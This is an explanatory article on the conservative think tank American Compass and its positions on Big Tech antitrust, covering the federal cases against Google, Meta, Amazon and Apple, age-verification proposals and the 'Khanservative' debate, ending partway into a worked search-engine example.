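# American Compass on Big Tech, Antitrust and Frontier AI Companies

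## American Compass, antitrust law and the four cases

American Compass is a conservative think tank in Washington, D.C., that works on American economic policy. Oren Cass founded it in 2020 and serves as its chief economist. The think tank rejects the view, long dominant among Republicans, that government helps the economy most by staying out of it. The American Conservative, a magazine, listed "aggressive antitrust enforcement" among American Compass's proposals, along with generous child benefits and a tax on financial transactions, and said such interventions would have been unthinkable for a conservative think tank ten years earlier. Antitrust law is US law against monopolisation, harmful mergers and agreements between competitors that restrain trade. The federal government is now using it against Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple, the four companies usually called Big Tech.

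### The organisation and its aims

Cass came from the Republican mainstream. He worked as a management consultant at Bain & Company from 2005 to 2015, earned a Harvard law degree during that time and ran domestic policy for Mitt Romney's 2012 presidential campaign, according to the Karsh Institute's *Oren Cass*, a biographical page at the University of Virginia. He then spent several years at the Manhattan Institute, a think tank, before starting his own.

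In January 2025 American Compass had ten staff and a budget of $2 million, according to Cass's editor's note to *The New Conservatives* (2025), an anthology of more than thirty essays. The note also gives the organisation's mission, which is to restore an economic consensus that emphasises "family, community, and industry". American Compass also publishes policy papers, a podcast and an online magazine, *Commonplace*. Staff and outside contributors sign their articles in the magazine, so an argument there is primarily its author's own.

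Its influence comes largely through Republican politicians. Vice President JD Vance called Cass's 2018 book, *The Once and Future Worker*, "among the most important I've ever read". Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote one of the essays in the anthology. The Washington Examiner's *The New Right rides again* (2025), a review of the anthology, traces Rubio's support to an anti-poverty plan that Cass drew up while working for Romney. It adds that two other contributors, Wells King and Elbridge Colby, hold posts in the Trump administration. King was previously American Compass's research director. Neither Vance's praise nor Rubio's essay, as the review describes them, concerns antitrust.

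"Market fundamentalism" is American Compass's critical name for the belief that free markets reliably produce good outcomes for society. Cass explained his objection to it in a November 2024 talk reported in the Harvard Gazette's *How free-market policymakers got it all wrong for decades*. He disagreed with Pat Toomey, who as a Republican senator had defined the market as the sum of all voluntary exchanges between free people. On that definition, a very large company has attracted many willing customers, and a regulator who intervenes is overriding their choices. Cass called the market a mechanism that "allocates labor and capital in response to conditions, rules, and institutions". If he is right, a company's size partly reflects rules that lawmakers chose and could change, and doesn't prove that the company serves the public. Cass also wants markets to strengthen the social fabric, foster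 domestic investment and let workers support families, as well as supply cheap goods, so by his standard low prices are not enough to determine whether a company has too much power.

Antitrust is one application of this outlook, but a minor one in the anthology. In his note, Cass lists antitrust enforcement among the subjects on which conservative leaders have begun "sounding strange new notes", but none of the book's eleven chapters is mainly about it. They cover topics such as trade, China, labour and the family.

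### The legal terms

Section 2 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the oldest federal antitrust statute, forbids a company to monopolise a market or attempt to do so, but merely being a monopoly is lawful. Under the test the Supreme Court set in *United States v. Grinnell* (1966), a plaintiff must prove that the company has monopoly power in a defined market and that it wilfully acquired or maintained that power, rather than growing through a better product, business skill or historical accident. Much of the dispute is over how to define the market, since a company with most of a narrow market may have a modest share of a wider one. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed in the Google search case, addresses both parts of the test. It defends the findings that Google had monopoly power in two markets, general search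 and the text advertisements that run beside search results, and that its contracts with browser companies were exclusive and harmed competition.

Section 1 of the same act concerns agreements, so a company acting alone cannot break it. Competitors who fix prices, rig bids or divide customers break the law whatever their reasons. Judges assess most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Section 1 also covers tying, in which a seller makes customers who want one product take a second as well.

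The Clayton Act of 1914 prohibits mergers and acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. Since 1976 companies have had to notify the government of large deals and wait before closing them, and officials use that time to decide whether to sue. The government can still challenge a deal years after it closes, even if officials cleared it during the waiting period.

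Two federal agencies enforce antitrust law. The Justice Department's Antitrust Division enforces the Sherman Act, and only it can bring criminal charges. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which Congress created in 1914, brings civil cases against "unfair methods of competition", which include Sherman Act violations, and also polices consumer deception. The agencies divide mergers and investigations largely by industry. State attorneys general can also sue under federal antitrust law and are co-plaintiffs in four of the five cases below.

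A court that finds a violation must then choose a remedy. Structural remedies change what the company owns, usually by making it sell a business, which is commonly called a breakup. Conduct remedies leave the company whole but set rules for its behaviour, for instance by banning certain contracts or making it share data with rivals. Someone then has to check compliance for years.

A dispute about the purpose of antitrust underlies these rules. The consumer welfare standard, dominant since the late 1970s, is a test of how business conduct affects consumers through price, output, quality and innovation. The legal scholar Robert Bork argued for it in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), and in 1979 the Supreme Court used his description of the Sherman Act as a "consumer welfare prescription". Neo-Brandeisians want antitrust to limit concentrated private power as well as harm to consumers. They take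 their name from Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice from 1916 to 1939 who distrusted large companies. Their best-known member is Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Joe Biden and first drew wide notice with a 2017 article on Amazon.

The difference is clear with online platforms, which are services where other people trade, publish or communicate on terms set by the owner. The owner of an online marketplace might keep prices low for shoppers while taking a growing cut from sellers who have no alternative. Under the consumer welfare standard, an enforcer has to show that this eventually harms consumers, perhaps through worse products or fewer new ones. A neo-Brandeisian would count the sellers' dependence as a harm in itself.

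### The federal cases

Administrations of both parties brought the current cases. During Donald Trump's first term, the Justice Department sued Google over search in October 2020, and the FTC sued Meta two months later. The Biden administration continued both suits, won the search ruling, and filed three more. One was a second suit against Google, over advertising technology, which Macpherson traced in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too* (2026). The others were against Amazon, filed on 26 September 2023 according to Rhodes's *Price Fixing* (2026), and Apple, filed in March 2024, as Miller noted in *Apple slams DOJ lawsuit* (2025). Trump's second administration has continued all five. It took the Meta case to trial and, according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026), is trying to revive it after losing. It has also discussed a settlement with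 Apple, as Constantin reported in *Apple is in early settlement talks with the DOJ* (2026).

| Case | Who sued, and when | Conduct alleged | Ruling | Remedy | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (search) | Justice Department and states, October 2020 | Paying to be the exclusive default search engine on phones and browsers | Unlawful monopoly, August 2024 | Conduct remedies, September 2025; no sale of Chrome | Both sides' appeals pending; the U.S. Department of Justice filed its final brief on 21 October |
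| Google (advertising technology) | Justice Department and states, January 2023 | Tying its ad exchange to its software for publishers; favouring itself in ad auctions | Unlawful monopoly, April 2025 | Conduct remedies, September 2026; no sale of the exchange | Google is appealing |
| Meta | FTC, December 2020 | Buying Instagram and WhatsApp to remove competitors | For Meta, November 2025 | None | FTC appeal pending, as MediaPost reported in October |
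| Amazon | FTC and states, September 2023 | Penalising sellers who charge less on other sites | None yet | None yet | Trial date of 29 March 2027, according to Rhodes; the parties dispute whether to keep it |
| Apple | Justice Department and states, March 2024 | Restricting apps and devices that compete with Apple's own or make it easier to leave the iPhone | Motion to dismiss refused, June 2025 | None yet | Before trial; Constantin reported settlement talks in July |

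No court has yet ordered a breakup. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* puts the two agencies' record in trying to break up large technology companies at 0–3, with the Amazon and Apple trials still to come.

**Google search.** According to the government, Google paid distributors tens of billions of dollars a year for default placement. Judge Amit Mehta's remedies order forbids exclusive contracts but still allows Google to pay Apple for a place on the iPhone (MacRumors, *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*, 2026). Google must also share search data with competitors and supply them with search results, and parts of the order cover its generative AI products. The order took effect on 3 February 2026. By late May, Google was not yet required to hand over any data because a five-member technical committee had not settled the licence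 terms, the privacy safeguards and the test for which companies count as competitors.

Google wants the appeals court to throw out the whole judgment, including remedies that last six years, according to PPC Land's *google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss*. It argues that Mehta punished it for outperforming its rivals. The Justice Department is also appealing. It argues that Mehta rejected its proposed ban on payments for default placement without deciding whether competition could recover otherwise. OpenAI and Microsoft are among the outside parties that filed briefs. Google and the Justice Department asked the court to hear argument as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

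The **Google advertising technology** case concerns the software that sells advertising space on websites. A publisher manages its space with a program called DFP, and an exchange called AdX auctions that space to advertisers. Google owns both, and Judge Leonie Brinkema found that it had unlawfully tied them. The government asked her to make Google sell AdX, but she refused on 2 September 2026, as Rijo reported in *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* (2026).

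*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (Montoya, 2026), which is critical of the decision, reports that Brinkema declined to order a sale because it would be complex, no buyer had committed to one, and AI might unsettle the market for display advertising on the open web anyway. Under the order, publishers who use DFP can reach Google's advertisers without going through AdX, and Google must give rival exchanges the same real-time data that AdX receives. These duties last six years; the government had asked for fifteen. The Justice Department praised the order but left itself room to appeal the refusal of a breakup, according to Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal*. Google has appealed, and publishers have urged a New York judge not to postpone their own trial because of that appeal, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year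 Delay'*.

**Meta.** The outcome depended on how the court defined the market. The FTC said that Meta monopolised "personal social networking services", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family. Meta replied that it competes with TikTok and YouTube for the same users' time. Judge James Boasberg agreed with Meta and ruled that it does not hold a monopoly now, whatever its position in the past. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has sided with Meta on appeal. Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law* reports that the Chamber and other outside parties dispute the FTC's account of social media competition and of its legal power to sue.

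**Amazon.** The FTC's argument centers on the Buy Box, the panel on a product page that holds the main purchase button. When several merchants offer the same item, Amazon's software picks one for the panel, and the FTC calls a place there a critical path to sales. The FTC says that since 2015 Amazon has disqualified sellers' offers when it finds a lower price on another site, and that until 2019 some contracts banned such discounts outright. A seller who fears losing the Buy Box has a reason not to charge less on other sites, even those where selling costs less. The FTC and the states put the cost to American consumers at more than $11 billion a year, Rhodes reports, while Amazon says its pricing rules protect customers' trust. Judge John Chun will decide the case in Seattle without a jury. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether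 delay in a California case against Amazon should push back the federal trial.

The monopoly case against Amazon is separate from a newer suit over how the company described and ran its advertising auctions. Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions* reports that the FTC and 22 states accused Amazon on 31 August 2026 of secretly overcharging advertisers by more than $20 billion. Amazon (2026) called the suit misguided and said that its average price per click, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat from 2019 through 2024.

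**Apple.** The Justice Department alleges that Apple blocked "super apps", which bundle many services in one program, discouraged outside messaging and cloud-streaming apps, restricted rival digital wallets and made competing smartwatches work less well with the iPhone. Apple has since opened up several of these areas, including mini apps, cloud streaming and the iPhone's payment chip. Constantin reported in July that Apple had made several settlement offers in 2026 and that the department's antitrust chief wanted to resolve inherited cases quickly. In October the two sides still disagreed about whether Apple must produce more recent documents, according to AppleInsider's *Apple & DOJ antitrust suit reaches impasse over document collection* (2026).

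## Why American Compass treats Big Tech as three separate problems

All five federal cases are about market power. In 2021 Oren Cass argued that market power is only one of three problems that politicians treat as one when they talk about Big Tech, and perhaps not the most important. He made the argument in the Financial Times and, more fully, in *The biggest tech challenges for policymakers go far beyond “Big Tech”*, the foreword to American Compass' collection of essays on the digital economy, *Lost in the Super Market*.

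The market-power problem is that a company running a platform can dictate terms to everyone who depends on it. The complaint is not about size alone, and Cass pointed out that Microsoft was many times larger than Facebook (since renamed Meta) but drew far less criticism. For example, someone who writes a puzzle game for the iPhone has to distribute it through Apple's App Store. If Apple's terms are unfair, that is a market-power problem, unrelated to political speech or to how long people spend on their phones.

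Political influence is a separate problem. Most people can now reach a large audience only through services whose owners decide what to promote and remove. Much of the argument concerns Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields websites from liability for what their users post. Whether a site should be liable for a user's defamatory post is a question about speech, and it applies to a small forum as much as to Facebook.

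The remaining problem is harm that comes from digital markets themselves. Cass calls the digital economy a "Super Market" because it is extremely efficient and reaches into parts of life that used to be outside markets. The collection covers labour, attention and personal information. In an American Compass podcast, *All-Knowing Algorithms*, Cass gave the example of colleges that track which applicants open their emails and favour them in admissions. The example involves no monopoly or censorship, but applicants may not know how the college is judging them. Cass thought these harms had received the least political attention and needed the newest answers. The organisation has adopted his view, and the *Tech* section of its website describes challenges that go far beyond free speech and market concentration.

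Other contributors divided the problems differently. Chris Buskirk, editor of the magazine American Greatness, argued on American Compass's site that antitrust is only a partial solution and that control of political speech is the bigger issue. Cass thought the speech problem had little effect on most people's daily lives. In a 2022 Newsweek article, *An Early Conservative Victory in the War on Big Tech*, King treated censorship as a symptom of monopoly power. If King is right, stronger antitrust enforcement would also do much to solve the speech problem. Cass's foreword gives King's view some support, since he traces both problems to control of platforms.

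### Why Google and Facebook get different remedies

In the Financial Times, Cass compared Google with Standard Oil and called for its breakup. He compared Facebook and Twitter (now X) with railroads and wanted them regulated like utilities, which leaves a monopoly whole but imposes duties on it. He was more tentative in the foreword, where he wrote that breaking up Google "could provide similar relief" and compared only Twitter with a railroad.

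The distinction depends on natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve better or more cheaply than several could. Standard Oil dominated American refining, but oil companies can operate side by side, so its 34 successors could each do business separately after the Supreme Court ordered its breakup in 1911. A second railroad beside the first, however, may waste money. Congress left the railroads whole and in 1887 required them to charge reasonable rates and not to favour some shippers over others. A social network is like the railroad because people join to reach those already there. If a court split Facebook into four networks, users would lose touch with some friends or drift back to whichever network most of them chose.

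Neither remedy is complete. Google's search engine, browser and advertising exchange could plausibly operate as separate companies, but Google also owns YouTube, and Cass asked who would watch a rival to it. By his reasoning, YouTube would still be a natural monopoly after a breakup and would also need utility-style regulation. His foreword does not specify which parts of Google to separate or what fair service would mean on Twitter, where it might require carrying every lawful post, ranking posts neutrally or something else. On liability, he disliked both obvious choices: making Facebook answer for everything its users post, which would encourage censorship, and having it give up control of what appears.

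A review on American Compass's own site questioned Senator Josh Hawley's use of the railroad comparison in his book *The Tyranny of Big Tech*, noting that John D. Rockefeller, at his height, was four times as rich as Jeff Bezos. That weakens Hawley's claim that today's companies have as much power over the country as the railroads once did. It weakens Cass's argument less, because he compared tech companies to railroads on the grounds that both tend towards monopoly.

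Cass proposed neither remedy for Amazon or Apple. He wrote that if either company is restraining trade, the Sherman Act already forbids it, though the act may need updating. That leaves the decision to the courts, where both companies now face monopoly suits. American Compass does not appear to have published a more specific competition remedy for either company.

King's "early conservative victory" was the Merger Filing Fee Modernization Act of 2022, which the House had just passed when he wrote. He called it a bold first step and credited two Republicans, Representative Ken Buck and Senator Mike Lee, with recognising monopoly power as the cause of Big Tech censorship. The bill raised the fees that companies pay to notify the government of the largest mergers and lowered them for small ones. It also required merging companies to disclose subsidies from countries such as China and helped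 state attorneys general keep their antitrust suits in the courts they had chosen. Congress enacted it as part of the 2023 spending law, which President Biden signed in December 2022. The act strengthened enforcement but put no new duties on platforms. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would have stopped the largest platforms from favouring their own products, never reached a floor vote in that Congress.

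### What breakups would leave in place

Cass's reasons for looking beyond the size of the companies run roughly as follows:

1. Digital technology makes it much easier for buyers and sellers to find each other, and it has extended buying and selling to things like attention and personal data.
2. In some of these areas, companies profit from conduct that harms people or weakens families, neighbourhoods and other things whose value is not mainly commercial.
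3. The profit comes from the technology and the business model, so small companies have the same incentives as large ones.
4. A breakup changes the number and size of the companies but not those incentives.

The harms would therefore remain even if the government broke up every large firm. Some could get worse, because breakups are meant to increase competition, which Cass thinks is sometimes part of the problem. He wrote that "so much disintermediation and competition can also create new costs". Disintermediation here means the removal of go-betweens such as employers. The argument's most disputable claim is that small companies have the same incentives as large ones. No government has broken up a large social media company, so the evidence is indirect.

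Targeted advertising mostly supports Cass. Alec Stapp, then at the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, disagreed with him about the harm, but his essay for American Compass cited a literature review which found that targeting people by their personal data doubles or triples advertising revenue. Publishers such as the New York Times also target ads, so the companies formed by breaking up Google would presumably continue to do so. Google and Facebook now keep personal data to themselves and sell advertisers access to an audience, but separate companies might trade the data. Market power is still part of the advertising problem to the extent that users have nowhere else to go, and a breakup could help by giving them alternatives. Cass conceded in the podcast with Stapp and King that an ordinary user who dislikes the platforms' terms can do little "besides moving to a cabin".

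King's case is stronger on location data. In American Compass' *Selling the Digital Soul*, he wrote that smartphones send out precise location data without their owners' knowledge. He said in the podcast that people expect a navigation app to track them, but don't expect that other companies may obtain the data or that it may be used to find someone who has skipped bail, for example. Much of this trade runs through data brokers, which collect and sell personal information and are unknown to most consumers. Breaking up Google would not affect these brokers, which Stapp described as tiny beside the big platforms.

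Children's use of social media also fits the argument. Several smaller networks would still compete for the same hours after school, and any network that turned away underage users would lose them to the others. Snapchat, whose owner is much smaller than Meta, rewards users for exchanging messages on consecutive days, a feature that Hawley has proposed banning. More choice might help families who want a safer network, but only if their children's friends switched too.

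### The dissenting essays

The collection paired each writer who worried about digital markets with one who was less worried. The less worried writers mostly disputed that there was much harm to correct.

On labour, Neil Chilson of the Charles Koch Institute argued in American Compass' *Freedom from Market Frictions* that companies like Uber simply lower transaction costs, the time and trouble of finding a trading partner, agreeing terms and trusting the other side. Money did the same when it replaced barter. Chilson cited a study in which 96 percent of women working through such platforms named flexible hours as the main benefit, and he called some critics of this work paternalistic. In *Frictionless Exchange*, an American Compass debate with Wingham Rowan, who wants governments to set up public alternatives, he said that bad outcomes for some workers on some platforms do not prove a market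 failure. He also denied that this labour market is a natural monopoly, since many platforms operate in it. That is a good answer to anyone who blames gig work on monopoly, but Cass had put gig work in a separate category. Chilson is less convincing on what workers can bargain for, since he accepted that platforms need not compete very hard for them when so many people want the work. Hill (2021), in *The 'Uber Economy' Needs Guardrails*, complained that neither man seemed to understand the market from the freelancer's side.

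Peter Suderman of the libertarian magazine Reason compared fears about social media with earlier panics over novels and over pinball, which New York City banned from 1942 to 1976. In his essay for American Compass, he called the internet different "only in degree, not in kind" and said that people can log off. Facebook's daily users in the United States and Canada fell in each of the last two quarters of 2020, while the pandemic kept people at home. This counts against the idea that adults are helpless or that today's giants will last forever. Matthew Crawford, his opponent in American Compass' *Attention Economy*, replied that small rewards at unpredictable intervals can make people use social media compulsively, and that journalists and job-seekers often need to stay on it.

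Suderman's argument is weakest for children, who are not yet good at managing their own time. The review he cited to cast doubt on internet addiction is also dated, since it covered studies from 1996 to 2006, before the iPhone existed. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube liable in a trial over social media addiction.

Stapp objected that without targeting, services would have to charge users more or invest less. He would treat privacy as a means to things like fairness and safety, and let people trade it away when they gain from doing so. He also showed why paying people for their data would disappoint them. Facebook's revenue per user in the United States and Canada was $163.86 in 2020, and a fifth of that is less than $3 a month. King agreed that people give up data for convenience, but he doubted that they know what companies will do with it. In one experiment that Stapp cited,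 most people told a video shop their income in return for one euro off a DVD. The result shows that people will trade their data, but not that they understand where it might end up. The two men nearly agreed on data brokers. Both favoured limits on selling individual profiles and on using data for purposes unrelated to the service that collected it.

### The Five Principles and online age verification

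American Compass's own answer to these harms starts with the Five Principles of Tech Governance, which closed the collection. Cass wrote them with King and Chris Griswold, the policy director, as he explained in a later essay for American Compass. In brief, American Compass holds that a free nation should:

1. protect children from interactive platforms, which it considers more like alcohol than sugary soda;
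2. guarantee every citizen a private life that companies and the government cannot enter;
3. require human judgment, and an explanation from an accountable person, when an algorithm affects someone's rights or livelihood;
4. insist that companies respect individual choice, and treat it as deceptive to tailor products without a request, using data that people did not choose to disclose;
5. apply American law to every company doing business in the country.

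These are aims rather than draft legislation, and none calls for a breakup. Taken literally, the fourth would rule out much of today's targeted advertising. It is also unclear how far American Compass would go to protect privacy. The full statement rejects a market in the most personal data, but King told Stapp that an inalienable right to digital privacy would be the wrong approach.

American Compass has done its most detailed work on children. *An Online Age-Verification System* (2022) proposed that the Social Security Administration, which already holds most people's dates of birth, run a public age-checking service. A user would enter a Social Security number, receive a temporary code by text or email, and give that code to a website. The website would check the code against the government's database and learn only the user's age. American Compass argued that platforms had no commercial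 reason to build a reliable system, and that existing checks were either intrusive or easy to cheat.

Private checks carry risks. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Toward a Federal Framework for Online Age Assurance*, the verification company Sumsub took 18 months to discover a breach of its systems. But under the public system, the government could learn a good deal about what people do online if the agency recorded which websites checked which codes. That would go against American Compass's own principle on privacy. American Compass did not say in the brief whether the agency would keep such records, or how to stop a child from using a parent's number.

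Griswold also backed the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors. McGarry (2024), in *American Compass Dodges KOSA’s Deficiencies*, objected that officials in Washington had already shown they were willing to violate the First Amendment. The bill passed the Senate 91–3 in July 2024 but died in the House.

In a 2026 paper for American Compass, Brad Littlejohn, its director of programs and education, proposed regulating contracts instead of speech to avoid such objections. He argued that an app's terms of service are a contract, and that children generally cannot make binding contracts without a parent. He wants Congress to pass the App Store Accountability Act, which would require Apple and Google to keep users' age categories, link each minor's account to a parent's and get the parent's consent for every download. Apple and Google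 prefer a bill that Littlejohn considers essentially voluntary. Utah, Texas and Louisiana have passed versions of the act, but a federal judge blocked Texas's as a restriction on speech. Littlejohn expects an appeals court to reverse that decision.

This plan uses the App Store control that Cass had identified as the source of complaints about Apple. Two companies can check ages for nearly the whole phone market because almost every app passes through their stores. If an antitrust remedy opened the iPhone to other app stores, the law would have to cover those too. Congress has not settled on an approach. In August 2026 ITIF, a technology policy think tank, wrote that each of the competing age-verification bills solved some problems and created others.

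## The dispute over "Khanservatives"

American Compass thinks antitrust can solve only part of the Big Tech problem, but some of its sharpest critics attack it for wanting too much antitrust. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) called American Compass "ground zero for Khanservative thinking" in *“Khanservative” Antitrust Is Not the Answer to the Failure of Neoliberalism*. A Khanservative is a conservative who supports the kind of antitrust enforcement Lina Khan pursued as chair of the FTC.

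Ball and Mullins's *Biden’s trustbuster draws unlikely fans*, published in the Wall Street Journal on 25 March 2024, brought the word to a wide audience. It reported that these Republicans used the name for themselves and tended to be younger and "Trumpier" than their colleagues. In a reply for the Lexington Institute, a think tank, Paul Steidler's *‘Khanservatives’ Have Radical Economic Beliefs* (2024) singled out Senators Josh Hawley and JD Vance and Representative Matt Gaetz. Gaetz told the Journal that his party was becoming more working-class and so less willing to excuse whatever big business does. Opponents soon used the name as an insult. Joel Thayer, president of the Digital Progress Institute, complained in Newsweek that libertarian defenders of Big Tech applied it to all conservative support for antitrust to make that support look unprincipled.

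Khan had Republican admirers from the start. Twenty-one Republican senators voted to confirm her in 2021, according to the Washington Examiner's *The new trustbusters*, and some said they did so because she would rein in social media platforms. But Vance said in NOTUS's *The Biden Official With MAGA Admirers* that he was probably one of the few Republicans who thought she was doing a good job. Hawley liked her "renewed vigor" but called her leadership a mixed bag and too political. Representative Jim Jordan, who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, said she had been terrible.

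### Three positions under one name

Some conservatives simply want officials to enforce existing law more firmly. Thayer supported the Justice Department's suits against Google and Apple because they fit the consumer welfare standard. He opposed Khan's FTC, accusing it of propping up competitors instead of helping consumers.

Others want to replace the consumer welfare standard. In 2021 Hawley proposed a bill that would have banned all acquisitions by companies worth more than $100 billion and effectively ended the standard.

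A third group wants to use antitrust against what it regards as censorship of conservatives. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump chose to lead the FTC in 2025, opened a public inquiry into censorship by technology companies. Norm Singleton of the Market Institute, a free-market group, was describing such efforts when he defined a Khanservative as a conservative who uses neo-Brandeisian methods for conservative goals. Senator Mike Lee, who voted against Khan, was more cautious. He said censorship does not violate antitrust law but is a symptom of market power, so ordinary enforcement might reduce it. King had made much the same argument for American Compass.

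Cass is closest to those who want firmer enforcement. He told the Examiner in 2021 that "Chicago School libertarian economic dogma is not conservative" and that conservatism is "hugely skeptical of power". The Chicago School is the group of economists and lawyers, including Robert Bork, who made economic efficiency the goal of antitrust. Cass rejected their doctrine without naming another legal test. He doesn't need one to argue, as he does, that the Sherman Act already forbids Amazon and Apple to restrain trade. He also criticised the Biden White House for pressing platforms to remove supposed misinformation about COVID-19. He cited that pressure as evidence that the left had embraced corporate power, not as grounds for an antitrust suit.

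His interviews suggest the same. Khan appeared on his podcast in December 2024, in the last weeks of her chairmanship, for American Compass' *Checking Corporate Power with FTC Chair Lina Khan* (2024). In its description of the episode, American Compass blames weak enforcement for harm to consumers, small businesses and politics. Cass later interviewed Gail Slater, then head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, for American Compass' *Policing Monopolies with Gail Slater*. That episode's description mentions an approach that "aims to restore market discipline without expanding the regulatory state". American Compass does not appear to have called for replacing the consumer welfare standard or for using antitrust to punish censorship.

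### The conservative case and its critics

Mark Meador, a Republican FTC commissioner, has made the fullest conservative case for stronger enforcement, in *Antitrust Policy for the Conservative* (2025). He wrote that the views in it were his alone, though he presented a shorter version on 1 May 2025 at an event hosted by American Compass and the Conservative Partnership Institute. Slater had made some of the same points a few days earlier, in her first formal speech as antitrust chief.

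Meador argues that private power can coerce people much as public power does. Conservatives distrust big government because concentrated power invites abuse, and he wants them to be as suspicious of companies. The usual objection is that a company cannot use force and its customers can refuse its terms. Meador replies that a company can still cut people off "from commerce, speech, and even your bank account", and that the freedom to refuse means little when there is no other seller. Cass made a related argument in a review of Sohrab Ahmari's book *Tyranny, Inc.* that American Compass reposted. He wrote that market fundamentalists rest their whole case on consent. If people accept a company's terms only because they have no alternative, their acceptance is poor evidence that the market serves them well.

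A libertarian reply in Reason magazine argued that a larger government necessarily reduces people's liberty, whereas Walmart or Microsoft can gain market share without doing so. ITIF questioned whether there was any harm, arguing that neither profits nor industry concentration had risen as one would expect if antitrust had failed, and that large firms treat workers better than small ones do. Companies with more than 500 employees pay 38 percent more than those with fewer than 100, and workplaces with fewer than 250 workers are four times as likely to lay people off as those with more than 5,000.

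These figures are a good answer to the slogan "big is bad", which Meador borrows from conservative complaints about government. They are weaker evidence about monopoly, because a company can employ thousands of people and still face strong competition. ITIF was more persuasive when it argued that none of the abusive employers Ahmari cited was a monopoly or even part of an oligopoly. Breaking up Google would not help those employers' workers. Cass had made a similar point about digital markets, where he thought small companies could do the same harm as large ones.

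Slater gave the clearest version of the next premise, that concentration invites heavier regulation, in *The Conservative Roots of America First Antitrust Enforcement*. She pointed to the 2008 financial crisis, after which the government imposed new rules on banks it had considered too big to fail, and asked whether it could have avoided those rules by keeping the banks from growing so large. She compared antitrust to a scalpel and regulation to a sledgehammer, because an antitrust remedy binds only a company that has broken the law, and only until competition recovers, while regulation binds a whole industry indefinitely. Large companies may also capture their regulators and use the rules to keep competitors out.

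Critics saw antitrust itself as the dangerous expansion of government. ITIF's 2024 paper *“Khanservatives” Are Wrong About Big Tech* warned that future Democratic administrations would use a politicised antitrust law for their own ends, and noted that one FTC commissioner already wanted to use it for racial equity. ITIF also argued that American companies need to be large to compete with China's subsidised giants, because only big companies can afford the research required. Slater answered that America should trust its own system and not try to become more like China. ITIF replied that breaking up large companies would make America more like Burundi, which it said had the highest share of employment in small businesses.

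Meador answered in more detail, arguing that a monopolist has little reason to develop anything that would threaten its existing business. He cited research showing that patenting in telecommunications rose 19 percent after the breakup of AT&T, and a Congressional Budget Office report that small drug companies devote a greater share of their research to new drugs than large ones do. This evidence undermines the claim that invention depends on monopoly, but it doesn't show that small companies can pay for the most expensive research, an issue central to ITIF's argument about China.

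Antitrust and regulation also differ less in practice than Slater suggests. The conduct remedies against Google, for example, will need years of supervision. Not everyone at American Compass shares her preference for lawsuits, since Cass wanted to regulate Facebook and Twitter like utilities.

The remaining premise is that antitrust is law enforcement. Slater meant that officials must apply the statutes Congress wrote, respect precedent and prove each violation in court. Meador added the constitutional argument that judges who weighed low prices against the survival of small businesses or the health of democracy would be making political choices that belong to elected legislators. He therefore agrees with Bork that judges should look only at consumer welfare.

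But Meador thinks Bork defined consumer welfare wrongly. Bork's measure adds together everyone's gains and losses, including those of the monopolist's owners. Meador would count only consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they actually pay. Where a company deals with other businesses or with workers, he would count the effect on them instead. He would also have courts worry more about permitting harmful conduct than about forbidding harmless conduct, the reverse of the Chicago School's priority. He would let a company defend a merger on efficiency grounds only if the savings were likely, depended on the merger, arose in the same market as the harm and went mainly to consumers.

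This makes the dispute over the standard narrower than it sounds. The International Center for Law & Economics' *A Hipster and a Hillbilly Walk into a Bar* said that conservative populists and neo-Brandeisians were both willing to abandon consumer welfare. That is true of Hawley's bill but not of Meador. RealClearMarkets' *Conservatives Should Stick With the Consumer Welfare Standard* (2024) warned that if enforcers could block a merger in the name of "human flourishing", progressives could block one in the name of "climate justice". It called on Congress to write the standard into law. Meador also wants Congress to do this, but with his own definition of the standard.

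They disagree more about mergers. Steidler wrote that a merger should go ahead if it will not harm consumers. He added that many small-business owners plan to sell eventually, and that Khan's FTC was discouraging such sales. Singleton complained that Slater and Ferguson had kept the Biden administration's merger guidelines, and attributed a slump in deals in early 2025 partly to this and partly to Trump's tariffs. Meador accepts that the prospect of a sale attracts investment in start-ups. But he worries that it also leads founders to build additions to a dominant company's products, which the company might buy, instead of something that could replace them. The law professor Christopher Sagers disputed that Biden's officials had been unusually aggressive. He wrote that mergers increased during those years while enforcement against them fell, on some measures to its lowest rate in more than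 two decades.

Singleton's complaint about political motives is harder to dismiss. Ferguson's FTC also investigated Media Matters, a liberal activist group, until a court blocked the investigation on First Amendment grounds. Meador's legal test gives officials no reason to consider a company's politics. But he ended his paper by saying that powerful companies "increasingly declare open war" on the country's moral values, which is unlikely to reassure anyone who suspects that politics guides the choice of targets.

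### A free search engine under each standard

Suppose one of several competing free search engines gains a monopoly by paying phone makers for exclusive default placement. Its users still pay nothing, but they may be worse off if the company shows more advertisements, collects more data or stops improving its results. These losses count under the consumer welfare standard but are hard to prove because nobody can observe how good the search engine would have become with competition.

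Advertisers do pay. Say they used to buy 100 million clicks at $1 each, which just covered the company's costs. Once it is a monopoly, it charges $1.20 and sells 95 million. Advertisers pay an extra $19 million for the clicks they still buy and lose roughly another $500,000 in value from the ones they give up. The company gains the $19 million, and suppose being a monopoly also saves it $2 million in running costs.

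| Standard | What counts as harm | Result in this example |
|---|---|---|
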